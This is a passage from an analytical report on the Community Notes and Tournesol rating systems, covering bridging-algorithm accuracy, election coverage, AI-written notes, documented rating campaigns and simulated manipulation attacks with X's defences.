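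A simpler change, lowering the threshold of the Gaussian scorer, might work as well. In Laprevotte's reconstruction of that scorer, notes added only by the lower threshold scored about two percentage points higher than notes added only by his rule. Much of the benefit may therefore come from requiring fewer ratings, whatever the method. X has not deployed the rule, and replaying old data cannot show how earlier publication would change later ratings. The rule would also make it easier for a few coordinated accounts to get a note published. Because it bases its standard on past decisions, it would carry any bias in what X has published into new decisions.

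### Accuracy with honest raters

The true helpfulness of a real note is unknown, so Truong and colleagues at Indiana University tested the core algorithm on artificial notes whose helpfulness they had set. They first had 2,000 honest raters judge all 2,000 notes. The algorithm published all but 1.3% of the helpful notes, and 7% of the notes it published were unhelpful.

The next simulation imitated the pattern of ratings on X, with 20,000 notes, 10,750 raters and about 1.8 million ratings, less than 1% of all possible ratings. The algorithm now suppressed over 40% of helpful notes across the plotted conditions, although the paper's discussion gives 30–40% for the mildest case. When raters differed widely in leniency, it suppressed more than 80% of helpful notes. When the notes were highly polarised, almost 80% of those it published were unhelpful. Both kinds of error fell when people tended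 to rate notes from the opposing side.

The contrast is somewhat overstated, because the researchers not only made ratings scarcer in the second test but also gave the notes a wider spread of helpfulness. The errors were also milder than the percentages imply. In the second test, without polarisation, the published notes were on average only about 1% less helpful than a perfect selection, so most of the wrongly published notes were close to the threshold. The code dates from June 2025, before the Gaussian scorer was introduced. Still, the artificial raters behaved exactly as the model assumes, with one viewpoint each and no intent to deceive, and real raters are unlikely to be easier to model.

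### The case for cross-camp agreement

Bridging makes it hard for a majority to take over the system. Selvam and colleagues explain that the model attributes one camp's support for a note to the viewpoint term, even if the camp is large and unanimous, so that support does little to raise the note's helpfulness. A group that wants to publish its own notes has to win over opponents or, as their paper demonstrates, impersonate them.

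Notes that pass this test also seem to please a wider range of readers. In a survey of 7,387 Twitter users in December 2021, Wojcik and colleagues compared notes chosen by matrix factorization with those chosen by the 84% rule and with notes in general. Democrats rated the matrix factorization notes about 3 percentage points more helpful, and Republicans about 10 points more. Twitter used the same survey to choose among eight candidate algorithms, so the results probably overstate how well the chosen one performs. Nearly 80% of Democrats found its notes helpful, but only about half of Republicans did.

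*The trust consensus paradox*, an analysis by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, reports that people across the political spectrum appear to trust Community Notes. It attributes this trust to the system's collaborative design and transparency, and to the explanations in the notes. Requiring agreement across camps may contribute, but the finding does not show how much, because a professional fact-checker could also publish methods and explain verdicts.

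Agreement across camps can also be a sign of accuracy, because people on one side will usually resist a false claim that flatters the other. Laprevotte cites a study in which medical professionals judged 98% of notes about COVID-19 vaccines accurate. But people on both sides can share a mistake, and the model would then rate a mistaken note as helpful.

### True notes that one side rejects

A drawback of bridging is that a camp can keep a correct note off the platform by consistently rejecting it. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*, examined the periods around four elections and found that notes about the election were less likely to be published than notes in general.

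| Election | Notes about the election | All notes in the period |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | 6.9% | 14.7% |
| United Kingdom, 2024 | 8.2% | 10.9% |
| France, 2024 | 12.8% | 16.8% |
| Germany, 2025 | 8.6% | 11.9% |

Of the notes reporting scams, frauds and impersonation, 39% were published. These figures do not prove that X withheld accurate election notes, because elections may also attract more bad notes. Two other findings are better evidence that accurate notes go unpublished. In the United States, only 21.3% of notes that cited a professional fact-check were published, although that was well above the average. Truong and colleagues cite a study in which 74% of misleading posts with an accurate note never displayed it.

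One reply is that Wojcik and colleagues wanted notes that inform people and that readers with different views find helpful, and never meant the system to certify truth. A note that half the audience dismisses as propaganda might not correct many beliefs, and publishing it could weaken the trust that makes other notes effective. This is a fair defence of the rule as one tool among several. It is weaker when a platform replaces professional fact-checking with notes, as Meta has done in the United States, because then nothing else covers the claims on which the camps disagree. Tech Policy Press' *Community Notes and its Narrow Understanding of Disinformation* questions whether consensus is a worthy aim for moderation at all.

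Bouchaud and Ramaciotti favour combining the two approaches. They also stress that the platform decides how much contested material goes unanswered, because it sets the threshold and the penalties. A platform could lower the threshold during an election, but the simulations suggest that more unhelpful notes would probably also appear.

### Politics on one line

A single viewpoint number can represent only one kind of disagreement. In 2022, Wojcik and colleagues tried adding a second number, but it barely improved predictions, reducing the error from 0.076 to 0.073. Because they had little data, they preferred the simpler model, but they expected to add more numbers as the project grew.

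Andreou and Sirivianos repeated the exercise with far more data. On ratings not used to fit the model, one viewpoint number reduced the typical error from 0.377 to 0.309, a second reduced it to 0.290, and a third made almost no difference. They interpret the first number as left against right and the second as trust in institutions such as health agencies and mainstream news outlets. To check that the second number didn't just reflect certain topics, they estimated raters' positions without using notes on COVID-19 or Ukraine, then predicted ratings of those notes. The second number improved the predictions more than the first did.

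They then looked at notes that hardly divided left from right and had at least 100 ratings. X had published 71.5% of those that also caused little disagreement on the second axis, but only 11.7% of those that caused the most. Adding the second axis while keeping the current rule would not publish these divisive notes, because their estimated helpfulness was low even in the two-axis model. Some may be worse notes. But the single-axis model doesn't show that people at one end of the second axis found these notes helpful.

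The label "trust in institutions" is also uncertain, though the evidence that a second dimension exists is much stronger. Andreou and Sirivianos did not measure anyone's trust directly, and part of the pattern may reflect region or language.

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's findings support using one axis. They compared X's viewpoint number with independent estimates of users' politics in 13 countries. In each country, the number matched the main political divide well. In some, such as Japan and Brazil, that divide combined left and right with attitudes to elites. So the model seems to capture the most important local conflict without anyone specifying it, though it misses others.

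Adding an axis would also require X to decide what counts as bridging. X would publish even fewer notes if each had to win agreement across both divides. If agreement across either divide were enough, it would publish more, including notes that people who distrust institutions overwhelmingly reject.

### What the rule guarantees

Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) observe in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* that the bridging methods used for notes have had practical success but "lack formal theoretical guarantees". No one has proved which minorities the Community Notes rule protects, or from what. The protection depends on which divide the model happens to find, and the rule does not strictly require votes from both sides. About 2% of the notes that X published in Laprevotte's test had fewer than three ratings from one side.

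Chooi and colleagues propose a standard from voting theory, the proportional veto core. Under this standard, a group can block a proposed statement if its members all prefer the same large share of the pool of possible statements to it. In a population of 100, a group of 30 must agree on more than 70% of the pool, and a group of 10 must agree on more than 90%. Small groups can therefore veto only what they like least, while larger groups can veto more. The standard applies to every possible group, including those that no software has identified.

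This definition of common ground is clear but hard to apply to notes. It assumes that people can compare a proposal with many alternatives, whereas a rater usually judges only a few notes on a post. The result also depends on who fills the pool of alternatives. Chooi and colleagues tested their method on preferences that ChatGPT generated for imaginary people. Laprevotte's rule offers a weaker guarantee, but one that fits the existing data. As long as the raters' numbers and the list of precedents stay fixed, another favourable rating can never stop a note from being published.

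### Bridging and Tournesol's quantile

Tournesol's low quantile and the Community Notes model both stop a simple majority from deciding, but they protect different minorities. On Tournesol, objectors with a fifth of the voting weight can probably block a video. Suppose the two notes in the earlier example were videos, and raters scored them above 0 for "helpful" and below 0 for "not helpful". The partisan video, with 80 supporters and 20 opponents, would stay at 0. The shared video, with 70 supporters and 30 opponents, would fall below 0, even though it is the one Community Notes would publish.

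If the small camp shrinks to 5 people out of 100, Tournesol's rule would instead give the partisan video a positive score, because 5% is too few to block it. The Community Notes model would still reject the partisan note, with a helpfulness of about 0.31. Tournesol thus protects any large enough group, even if its members object for unrelated reasons. Community Notes can protect a much smaller camp if the model identifies it as a camp, but gives little weight to objections scattered evenly across both sides.

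Tournesol's approach is easier to analyse. Its designers can state how far one vote can move a video's score in the final step, and nobody gains influence by pretending to belong to another camp. But the approach treats a video that offends one community the same as one that a random fifth of viewers find dull.

Tournesol might have enough data to try bridging. It has 190,000 comparisons, while Wojcik and colleagues fitted their first model to 124,241 ratings by 3,261 people. However, those ratings covered only 7,088 notes, about 18 per note, while Tournesol's comparisons are spread over 35,000 videos. A trial would be most likely to work on the few hundred videos that many contributors have compared.

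## From collective scores to what people see

Collective judgments have no effect until they reach people's screens. Tournesol relies on its own website and a browser extension, which need no permission from YouTube but reach few people. Community Notes attaches labels to posts. A platform could also feed citizens' ratings directly into its ranking formula. Labels and ranking can reach nearly everyone on a platform, but the platform's owner sets the terms.

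### An extension, a label or a ranking signal

Tournesol's extension displays the project's recommendations on the YouTube home page. If each of the Firefox version's 1,707 users watched five hours of YouTube a day, they would account for less than 0.001% of the billion hours people watched daily in 2019. Even if Chrome added ten times as many users, the share would still be below 0.01%. A browser extension also can't change the YouTube apps on phones and televisions.

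A published Community Note appears directly below the post, where everyone who sees the post afterward can read it. People who scrolled past earlier saw the post without the note. X says it does not label or remove a post solely because it has a note, according to EconoTimes' *X Accounted for 55% of Tracked Midterm False-Claim Appearances, NewsGuard Says* (2026).

X has tested something closer to a ranking signal. In June 2025 it began asking some Community Notes contributors to rate certain posts and give reasons. Its software picked posts whose early likes suggested that they might appeal to people with different views, and X planned to use the contributors' answers to develop an open-source algorithm for finding such posts. In the announcement quoted by Social Media Today, X said the ratings would not affect a post's reach, but might later help "spotlight" posts liked by people who normally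 disagree. Pew Research Center described the goal as highlighting common ground and making the site less polarising.

In a July 24, 2025 post reproduced by The Express Tribune, X thanked the "small, random group" of contributors taking part. X does not appear to have publicly announced results or a launch since then. Even if X had adopted the idea, contributors would have judged only posts that had already attracted the right pattern of likes, so engagement would still have determined which posts they considered.

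### How many notes appear, and how late

Most notes never appear in public. According to Selvam and colleagues, people had written 1.85 million notes on X by late January 2025. Of these, 7.9% had the status "helpful", 4.0% "not helpful", and 88.1% "needs more ratings".

The name of that last status is misleading. Contributors had supplied 126.9 million ratings, an average of about 69 per note, and nearly 60% of those ratings were "helpful". *AI Writers on Community Notes* (Purnell, 2026) explains that some notes in the queue have too few ratings, while a filter holds back others that have dozens of ratings but get most of their support from one side. The study, written for the R Street Institute, an American free-market think tank, covers September 2025 to March 2026 and breaks down the queue only for notes written by AI programs. Of 22,499 such notes, 7,040 lacked ratings, which implies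 that the filter had stopped the other 69%. If human notes get stuck for similar reasons, recruiting more raters would help far fewer notes than the 88% figure suggests.

The notes that succeed often arrive late. In Purnell's data, the median human note waited 6.3 hours for its first verdict, favourable or not. The mean was 20.4 hours, because a tenth of the notes waited about 45 hours or longer. Only about one in six had a verdict within two hours. These waits are counted from when someone submits the note, so a reader who sees the post as soon as it goes up waits longer.

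Notes can also lose their verdicts. Purnell's timing figures cover 64,971 human notes that had received a verdict at some point, but only 51,248 had one when he downloaded the data, so about a fifth seem to have gone back into the queue.

### The 2026 midterms

The share of notes that X publishes does not show how many false posts go uncorrected. Before the US midterm elections of November 3, 2026, NewsGuard, a company that rates the credibility of news sites, said that Community Notes had failed to flag 93.1% of false claims about the elections (The Straits Times, *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says*, 2026).

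The 93.1% figure refers to posts, not claims. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's X 'Failed' to Flag 93% of False US Midterm Claims* (2026) reports that posts spreading 23 of 27 false claims, or 85%, had no notes. No whole number out of 27 gives 93.1%. Thirteen of the posts NewsGuard examined had notes. If those 13 are the remaining 6.9%, NewsGuard examined about 188 posts.

NewsGuard looked for posts that spread falsehoods it had already identified, so its sample is not a random sample of false posts on X. The percentage also counts every post equally, however many people saw it, and doesn't distinguish posts for which nobody had written a note from posts whose notes raters had not agreed on. Still, the posts without notes had drawn millions of interactions. At least four of the false claims came from Musk's account, which has 241.5 million followers, and none of them carried a note.

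Coverage was lower in a similar count in 2024. Fortune (2024) reported that the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit group, found that 209 of 283 misleading posts about that year's US elections (74%) displayed no accurate note. Each organisation chose its own sample, so the difference is not good evidence that coverage got worse.

During the Los Angeles mayoral race in June 2026, a rumour spread on X that the candidate Spencer Pratt had received none of 24,000 newly counted votes. Contributors wrote about fifty notes to correct it, but X displayed none of them. In *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election*, DiResta attributes this to raters who could not agree on verifiable facts. More notes on the same rumour would probably have failed for the same reason.

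The midterms were also the first nationwide US vote since Meta replaced professional fact-checking there with its own version of Community Notes. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta’s election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren’t always fact checks*, collected 6,519 notes that appeared on Facebook, Instagram and Threads between October 4 and November 3. That is about 210 a day, while Meta puts its average at 240. X published roughly 200 notes a day worldwide in the period Purnell studied, and about 300 a day in Laprevotte's later data. Meta's US programme therefore publishes about as many notes as X's global one, though Meta's covers several large platforms.

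About a quarter of Meta's notes were about US politics. Mantzarlis used an AI model to sort them, checked 5% by hand and agreed with the model 90% of the time. Some notes corrected false posts by politicians, which Meta used to forbid its professional fact-checkers from flagging. Many others gave unnecessary context or opinions rather than checking facts, so raters who usually disagree can agree on a note without it correcting anything.

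Outsiders cannot calculate what share of Meta's proposed notes succeed, because the company publishes only the successful notes from the previous 24 hours. X also publishes its ratings and unsuccessful notes. In March 2026 the Oversight Board, which Meta funds to review its moderation decisions, said Meta had promised to publish data "on par" with X's. Meta declined to tell Mantzarlis what it plans to publish.

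### Software that writes notes

X is using AI to increase the supply of notes. Developers can connect a program to Community Notes, and the program may write a note once users have requested one for a post. It looks for evidence, drafts the text and submits it, and human contributors then rate it like any other note. In *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms*, DiResta (2026) describes building such a program. Several AI models sort the requests, write drafts and check one another's work, and she approves each note before it goes to raters.

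Purnell compared 24 AI writers with human writers over seven months.

| | Human notes | AI notes |
|---|---|---|
| Notes written | 392,451 | 31,464 |
| Published as helpful | 8.9% | 18.0% |
| Labelled not helpful | 4.1% | 2.3% |
| Needing more ratings | 79.5% | 71.5% |
| Median wait for a first verdict | 6.3 hours | 6.0 hours |
| Ratings used per published note | 908 | 304 |

AI notes made up 7.4% of all notes but 13.9% of the published ones. X published a higher share of AI notes than of human notes in every main topic category. On politics, it published 15.8% of AI notes and 5.7% of human notes. AI notes did not reach readers any sooner, because both kinds of note wait for the same raters.

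Some of the advantage may come from the choice of posts. AI writers can submit notes only on posts that they classify as misleading, whereas about 18% of human notes argued that a post was not misleading. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) avoids this problem by comparing notes on the same posts. Li and Bakker ran an AI writer on X for three months. It wrote 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts, for which people had written 1,332 notes. More than 42,000 contributors rated the notes, and those on both the left and the right tended to rate the AI notes more favourably. These ratings are better evidence of quality than the publication rates.

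The AI notes in that test usually came after the human notes, because the program had to wait for requests, and they received a median of 22 ratings, compared with 51 for the human notes. The core Community Notes formula penalizes notes with few ratings, so Li and Bakker compared the notes again at equal exposure instead of relying on the platform's own scores.

The programs are worse at recognising when a post needs no correction. Half of the "not helpful" ratings on AI notes in Purnell's data included the complaint that the note was unnecessary, compared with 42% for human notes. One note correctly identified where a character in a meme came from but missed that the post was a joke. Contributors made this complaint 277,282 times, and Purnell estimates that they spent about 6,900 hours on those ratings.

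Purnell argues that X could nearly double the number of published AI notes by sending raters to the 7,040 notes that lack ratings. He assumes that these would do as well as the AI notes that reached a verdict, 88.8% of which were published. But that rate excludes notes blocked by the filter for one-sided support, which would surely block some of the 7,040 too. If the filtered notes count as failures, only about 26% of adequately rated AI notes were published. At that rate, the extra ratings would add about 1,800 published notes, not the 6,200 he projects. An increase of about a third still seems worth having.

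AI writers also depend on other people's reporting. Every AI note in Purnell's data cited at least one source, and news organisations and fact-checkers such as Reuters, the BBC and Snopes were among the most common. DiResta found that many state and local government websites block automated access, and that her program often could not read statements that election officials had posted on social media. It could then use the information only after a journalist or fact-checker had published it elsewhere. When a rumour is about something that happened an hour ago, someone still has to find out what happened. If platforms stop paying for professional fact-checking, AI writers may have less to cite.

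### What raters still decide

In the first three weeks of May 2026, eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of all visible notes on X, according to Indicator, a publication about digital deception. X published about 1,600 AI notes in February, while human writers had averaged more than 5,000 published notes a month since September. AI output must have more than tripled by May to reach half of the total, unless human output fell.

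Even before the programs arrived, a minority of people wrote most of the published notes. Indicator reports that in 2024, 30,000 to 40,000 people wrote at least one note in a typical month, and the most productive 1% wrote almost a third of the successful notes. But that 1% was still hundreds of people, whereas a mistake or slant in just one of eight programs can affect thousands of notes.

For months, the public did not know who ran these programs. Purnell noted that X had disclosed neither the operators nor their AI models, and in May Indicator described the operators as hobbyists and researchers. In October, DiResta reported that X itself runs the six AI writers that dominate Community Notes. Her six and Indicator's eight may not be the same accounts, so X's share of the notes published in May remains uncertain. Mahadevan reported in *How this bot compares to other AI Community Notes writers*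 that most of the eight used Grok, the AI model from X's corporate group. Grok can read the full discussion under any post on X and competing models can't, which gives the company's own writers an advantage over outsiders.

People still have the final say on each note. TheWrap's *X Says AI Will Create, But Never Rate, Community Notes* reports that when X opened the programme to AI writers in July 2025, Keith Coleman said AI would never rate notes because models make mistakes and can be biased. Users also request the notes that AI programs write. Coleman told Indicator that the growing number of published AI notes shows people value them. The ratings are evidence for this, since contributors who dislike a program's notes can keep them off the site.

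But raters can only accept or reject the notes that writers submit. Suppose a post uses a correct crime figure to support a false claim about immigrants. A note could confirm the figure, dispute the claim or explain how the figure was collected. All three could be accurate, and the writer chooses which one raters judge. Human contributors can write a competing note, but they have to find the time, while a program can answer requests all day. Purnell thinks AI writers appear optimised for what the bridging algorithm rewards, such as neutral wording and good sources. That could also push them towards the least controversial correction, though no study here has measured this.

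X has since announced that human writers will "refine" notes proposed by AI programs, according to Indicator. This gives people some influence over the wording, but the programs will still write the first drafts. The separation between writing and rating could also weaken, because Coleman's promise is a company policy and Purnell's recommendations already include a section on AI raters.

A draft note can mislead people even if raters never approve it. Columbia Journalism Review describes a draft note that wrongly said an MSNBC video of a large protest in Boston was from 2017. Only some users could see the draft, but screenshots of it spread, and Senator Ted Cruz wrote a post based on it, which he later deleted. If programs write more drafts, this could happen more often.

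AI writers have not solved the problem of contested claims. Both people and programs wrote notes on the Los Angeles rumour, and all of them failed. Five months after AI programs' share of published notes reached half, NewsGuard found that most of the election posts it examined had no published note. AI can write a well-sourced draft within minutes, but people who disagree about the election still have to accept it.

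### Who can switch the system off

Tournesol's association controls its scores and website but not YouTube. Google, which owns YouTube, could break the extension by redesigning the home page, and viewers who dislike Tournesol's recommendations can remove it. Working outside YouTube makes the project independent of YouTube's preferences, but it also means that almost none of YouTube's audience sees the recommendations.

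Community Notes contributors have the opposite problem. They work on a platform with a huge audience, but X decides how much agreement a note needs, where it appears and whether it affects the post's ranking. X could change any of these rules or close the programme without asking the contributors. X also runs some of the writers whose notes contributors judge.

This does not mean that X has suppressed notes on its owner. Musk has said that everyone, including himself, is open to correction. The requirement that opposing camps agree could by itself explain why none of his four false midterm claims had a note. Because X publishes its code and ratings, researchers can check whether the scoring treats notes on his posts differently. But access to the data also depends on the company. Selvam and colleagues point out that the data come with a 48-hour delay and that X's terms forbid outsiders from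 training models on the text of notes.

Meta's programme shows how little outside bodies can do once a platform has made a decision. The Oversight Board said that Community Notes was not an adequate replacement for fact-checking, but in September 2026 Meta began testing notes in 16 Spanish-speaking countries in Latin America as a step towards replacing its fact-checkers there. It gave no date for the replacement.

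A platform that wanted to give citizens real influence over ranking could commit in advance to using their ratings, publish how much weight the ratings get and let outsiders verify it. X made no such commitment to the contributors in its 2025 pilot. It asked them to help build an algorithm for finding posts that bridge divides, but X alone would decide whether that algorithm ever affected anyone's feed.

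## Manipulation: campaigns, simulated attacks and defences

Contributors to Community Notes cannot change its rules, but they can try to exploit them. A published note can embarrass a politician or a popular account, so their supporters have a reason to rate it down even if it is accurate. Journalists have documented a few such campaigns. Researchers have also used artificial data to simulate attacks, and have calculated how few extra ratings it would take to change the status of real notes.

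### Recorded campaigns

The best-documented campaign took place during the 2024 UK general election. Indicator's *Inside a pro-Conservative influence operation on Community Notes* identifies five X accounts that worked together to remove notes from 84 posts by Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and other accounts tied to the Conservative Party. Two were active almost exclusively during the election. The group rated down 97% of the corrective notes on those posts. It also wrote "No Note Needed" notes, which argue that a post is not misleading, and sometimes reused the same text.

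Notes on the 84 posts lost their "helpful" status more often than usual. The group may have caused this, but posts by party leaders during an election also attract many other partisan raters. Some notes survived the group's efforts, and some of its objections were correct. Indicator could not determine who ran the accounts. It calls the case possibly the first documented systematic manipulation of Community Notes for political purposes.

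Other campaigns recruited openly. The Columbia Journalism Review's *Get Noted* (2025) describes how a Telegram channel called Shadow of Ezra asked its more than 160,000 subscribers to rate a note as not helpful. The note refuted a claim by the channel's X account that a recorded phone call showed Jacqueline Kennedy using "vitamin B" as a code for methamphetamine. It became public about three hours after it was proposed, but went back to "needs more ratings" about a day later. The journalists searched an archive of social media posts for phrases such as "please rate this community note" and found at least twenty similar requests from Shadow of Ezra and a second channel.

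It is unclear how many subscribers were Community Notes contributors or did as the channel asked. The timing suggests the appeal worked, but Purnell's data suggest that notes often go back into the queue without any known campaign.

The Federalist's *‘Block Community Notes We Don’t Like’* (2024) reports a similar effort during the 2024 US presidential election. According to the article, an employee of the Democratic National Committee used the Harris campaign's server on Discord, a group chat service, to urge volunteers to rate down a note on a campaign post. Party staff also reportedly wrote notes and asked volunteers to rate them as helpful, and a training module explained how to earn the right to write notes. The Federalist is a conservative outlet that opposed Harris's side, and it does not say how many volunteers took part. It concludes that the effort was largely ineffective because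 of the bridging rule, which one user of the server complained about at length.

The same article suggests that so few of the campaign's misleading posts carried notes because of the volunteers' ratings, which is hard to reconcile with the effort being ineffective. Purnell's later data show that political notes usually fail anyway.

The evidence of foreign involvement is weaker. Alice, a company that sells tools for detecting harmful content, examined 2,018 posts promoting material from Pravda, a network of propaganda websites linked to a Russian state-led operation. Of these posts, 156 had Community Notes, and 12% of the notes supported Pravda's content, or about 19 notes if each post had one. Sincere readers could have written some of them.

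The appeals on Telegram and Discord asked real people to rate particular notes, so they did not depend on fake accounts. Many of those people may have sincerely disliked the notes. X's rules forbid coordinated manipulation, but a check that each account belongs to a separate person, such as Tournesol's trust score, would not stop campaigns like these.

### Hiding a note takes fewer people

Most of these efforts tried to hide notes rather than publish them. Hiding is easier under a bridging rule because a note needs support from both sides, so opposition from one side can be enough to stop it.

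The shared note from the earlier example shows how few people this can take. It had 80 raters from a large camp and 20 from a small one. Now suppose more people rate it, all as "not helpful".

| Additional "not helpful" ratings | Helpfulness if they come from the small camp | Helpfulness if they come from the large camp |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 0.397 | 0.43 |
| 5 | 0.388 | 0.42 |
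| 12 | 0.33 | 0.399 |

Four opponents from the small camp bring the note below the threshold of 0.40, while it takes twelve from the large camp. The model has less information about the small camp's opinion, so each additional rating from that side changes the estimate more. (As before, the calculation holds the raters' numbers fixed and leaves out X's additional safeguards.)

Four sincere opponents would have the same effect as four coordinated ones. Steve Nowottny, editor of the British fact-checking organisation Full Fact, told Indicator that partisan opposition could hide useful notes "whether coordinated or not", and called crowdsourced notes a fragile safeguard at best.

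### No recorded attack on Tournesol

There appears to be no public record of an attack on Tournesol. This is only weak evidence that it is secure, because its audience is so small that a creator who manipulated a score would gain few extra views.

An attack could also go unnoticed, because the average video has so few raters that ratings from two or three hostile accounts would look much like ordinary disagreement.

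The cap on unverified votes offers little protection here. A vote against a video seems likely to count four times as much as a vote for it. If so, four fully trusted supporters push the score up with a combined force of 1, while unverified accounts can together push it down with a force of up to 2.4, enough to take it below 0. At least 14 trusted supporters would be needed to outweigh the largest possible unverified vote. Tournesol's guarantee limits how far these accounts can move the score, but when the score is near 0, a small movement can make it negative.

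A larger Tournesol would have more raters per video and therefore better protection, but it would also give people more reason to attack it. The platform's record so far can't show which effect would be stronger.

### Whether people exaggerate when their answers count

Ordinary participants, as well as organised groups, may distort their answers if they know that a platform will act on what they say. Epstein, Pennycook and Rand (2020) tested this in *Will the crowd game the algorithm?* with 984 Americans, recruited to match the national population on age, gender, ethnicity and region.

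Each participant saw the names of 30 websites drawn from a list of 89: 10 mainstream news outlets, 10 highly partisan sites and 10 that mostly published false stories. Participants answered essentially the same two questions as in Facebook's 2018 survey, one about recognition and one about trust.

The researchers told a randomly chosen half of the participants that they would share the overall results with Facebook so that more people would see content from trusted sites. The other half were not told this. If people were gaming the system, those who had seen the message should have been worse at telling good sites from bad ones.

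The message did not make participants' ratings measurably worse. Across both groups, participants rated mainstream sites about 0.74 points higher than the others, and the message changed this gap by only 0.02 points. Given the margin of error, the true reduction could be as large as about 0.13 points, which would still leave most of the gap. Professional fact-checkers had also rated 60 of the sites. With Democrats and Republicans weighted equally, the public's ratings correlated with the fact-checkers' at 0.87 without the message and 0.88 with it.

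The message did make Democrats and Republicans disagree slightly more about the average site, when they thought their ratings would matter. Epstein and colleagues had not planned this analysis, and the result was only moderately strong (p = 0.035), but it is what one would expect if some participants answered strategically. The two parties exaggerated by similar amounts in opposite directions, so the effects cancelled out in the average.

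That reassurance depends on how a system combines the answers. An average cancels exaggeration only if both sides exaggerate equally and carry equal weight. A bridging rule is more vulnerable to exaggeration, because even balanced exaggeration widens the gap between the camps. A note that both sides would have rated fairly well could then look divisive and stay unpublished.

The participants also had less at stake than many Community Notes contributors. They were paid survey-takers, and they may have thought a university study mattered less than a survey run by Facebook itself, even with a promise to pass the results to Facebook. Some Community Notes contributors are committed partisans, and contributors can choose which notes to rate.

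Epstein and colleagues consider that last difference important because an organised group can flood a chosen target when anyone can rate anything. If the platform instead invites a sample of users, attackers can take part in large numbers only if it happens to invite many of them. X later built one of its defences on the same principle.

### Simulated attacks

Truong and colleagues explored how many hostile raters it would take to disable Community Notes altogether, which the recorded campaigns do not show. They added dishonest raters to their simulation of the core algorithm.

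In one set of runs, hostile raters tried to block every helpful note, without coordinating with one another. They rated unhelpful notes honestly, but for helpful notes they swapped their probabilities of rating the note "helpful" and "not helpful". Once about 12% of raters consistently behaved this way, the algorithm published only unhelpful notes. When hostile raters did this only about 70% of the time, it took more than 20% of raters to produce the same result.

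The collapse was sudden because of the filter that removes dissenting raters. While hostile raters were rare, the filter caught most of them or missed too few to matter. As their numbers grew, their ratings changed the verdicts that the filter used to identify dissenters, so it stopped removing them.

Truong and colleagues also simulated raters who targeted only one side's notes, as a party might do to protect its own politicians. The effects became visible when these raters made up about 5% of the total. When they made up about 20%, the algorithm suppressed all the helpful notes on the targeted side. It published around 1% of that side's notes, down from around 20%, while the other side's notes were almost unaffected.

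The damage went beyond notes that narrowly missed the threshold. When 25% of raters were hostile, the targeted notes that were still published were on average 55% less helpful than the notes a perfect algorithm would have published. The shortfall was about 8% for the other side's notes.

To suppress 90% of the targeted notes, hostile raters had to make up between 5% and 19% of raters, depending on how the honest raters behaved. This is the source of the often-quoted range of 5–20%. An attack needed the fewest hostile raters when the honest ones were polarised or chose which notes to rate according to their viewpoint. A preference for rating the other side's notes also made the system easier to disrupt, even though it reduced errors when nobody was attacking.

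The dataset that the researchers used as their model contained about 1.15 million raters, so on a platform the size of X, 5% would be roughly 58,000 people and 12% about 138,000. No recorded campaign came close to either number.

However, a group that wants to hide notes on a few posts can do so with fewer than 5% of all raters. The simulated attackers were chosen at random from the raters and targeted all helpful notes, or all those on one side, whereas the five pro-Conservative accounts concentrated on 84 posts. A typical note has a few dozen ratings, so five people can be a large share of its raters but a negligible share of the platform's. Indicator cites the simulation as consistent with its own findings, but the two studies concern different kinds of attack.

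The simulation may overstate the danger in other ways. Its hostile raters knew exactly which notes deserved publication, and the tests of indiscriminate sabotage ran only once for each combination of settings. It also used the core algorithm without all the protections X has added. Its most useful result is probably the explanation of how the filter fails, because any system that judges raters by their agreement with its own verdicts could fail in the same way.

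They suggest watching for a sudden fall in the share of one side's notes that reach the public. But the software would have to identify each note's side correctly, and its estimates can be wrong, especially during an attack. They also propose filtering out raters who undervalue published notes. That might catch saboteurs earlier, but it would also remove honest people who think that X publishes too many bad notes.

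### How close real notes are to the threshold

Early research on Birdwatch found that its original rule was open to coordinated abuse, as Wojcik and colleagues acknowledged when they introduced the bridging model. Bridging made that kind of abuse harder, but another kind remained possible. Selvam and colleagues studied a more sophisticated attack using real notes and ratings from X's public data.

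The model infers each rater's viewpoint from past ratings, so an account can acquire a false viewpoint by rating notes insincerely. A coordinated group could in principle pose as people from opposing camps and then support the same note, and the model would count their support as genuine agreement. Selvam and colleagues call the result "synthetic consensus". In a simulation, 100 artificial accounts acquired viewpoints spanning most of the range of real users.

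The researchers then calculated how many more ratings each note less than two weeks old would need to cross the publication threshold. They excluded older notes because X fixes a note's status after two weeks. The table shows the share of notes for which fewer than ten ratings would be enough. That share depends on how extreme the faked viewpoints can be, and the simulation reached only the moderate range.

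| Notes with a helpfulness score below | Moderate viewpoints only | Extreme viewpoints too |
|---|---|---|
| −0.05 (the level for "not helpful") | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.13 (the lowest quarter of notes) | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| 0.24 (the lower half) | 7.0% | 10.7% |
| 0.40 (all notes under the threshold) | 27.2% | 31.6% |

The study's headline figure of 10.7% therefore applies to the lower half of notes, under the assumption more favourable to attackers. "Lower quality" here means that the algorithm scored a note low. The researchers did not check whether the notes were accurate. Notes that raters had clearly rejected were safe from this attack, but those already close to the threshold were much more vulnerable.

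That exposure is partly a side effect of the missing ratings that Laprevotte documented. A few ratings, honest or dishonest, could decide the outcome for a note near the threshold.

Selvam and colleagues estimate that manipulating one note would cost about $30, nearly all of it for maintaining accounts with verified phone numbers. The estimate excludes any cost of waiting six months for new accounts to become eligible. It also covers only the core algorithm and assumes that nobody else reacts. In practice, a published note draws more attention, and the additional ratings could take it down again.

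The researchers also examined the reverse attack, in which dishonest raters try to remove a published note. A handful of hostile ratings would push many published notes below the threshold. The researchers discuss removal less than false publication, although it is closer to what the recorded campaigns attempted.

### X's defences

Four of the study's seven authors work on Community Notes at X, and a fifth was an intern there. They had an interest in presenting the system as well defended, but they also knew its safeguards and could change them. They ran all their experiments offline, and X deployed a new defence before they published the results.

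The new defence, called population sample filtering, uses the ratings that X has requested from contributors. Most people rate notes they come across or go looking for, so members of a coordinated group can all rate a note they have chosen. The filter recalculates the note's score using only the requested ratings. If the two scores differ too much, X does not publish the note.

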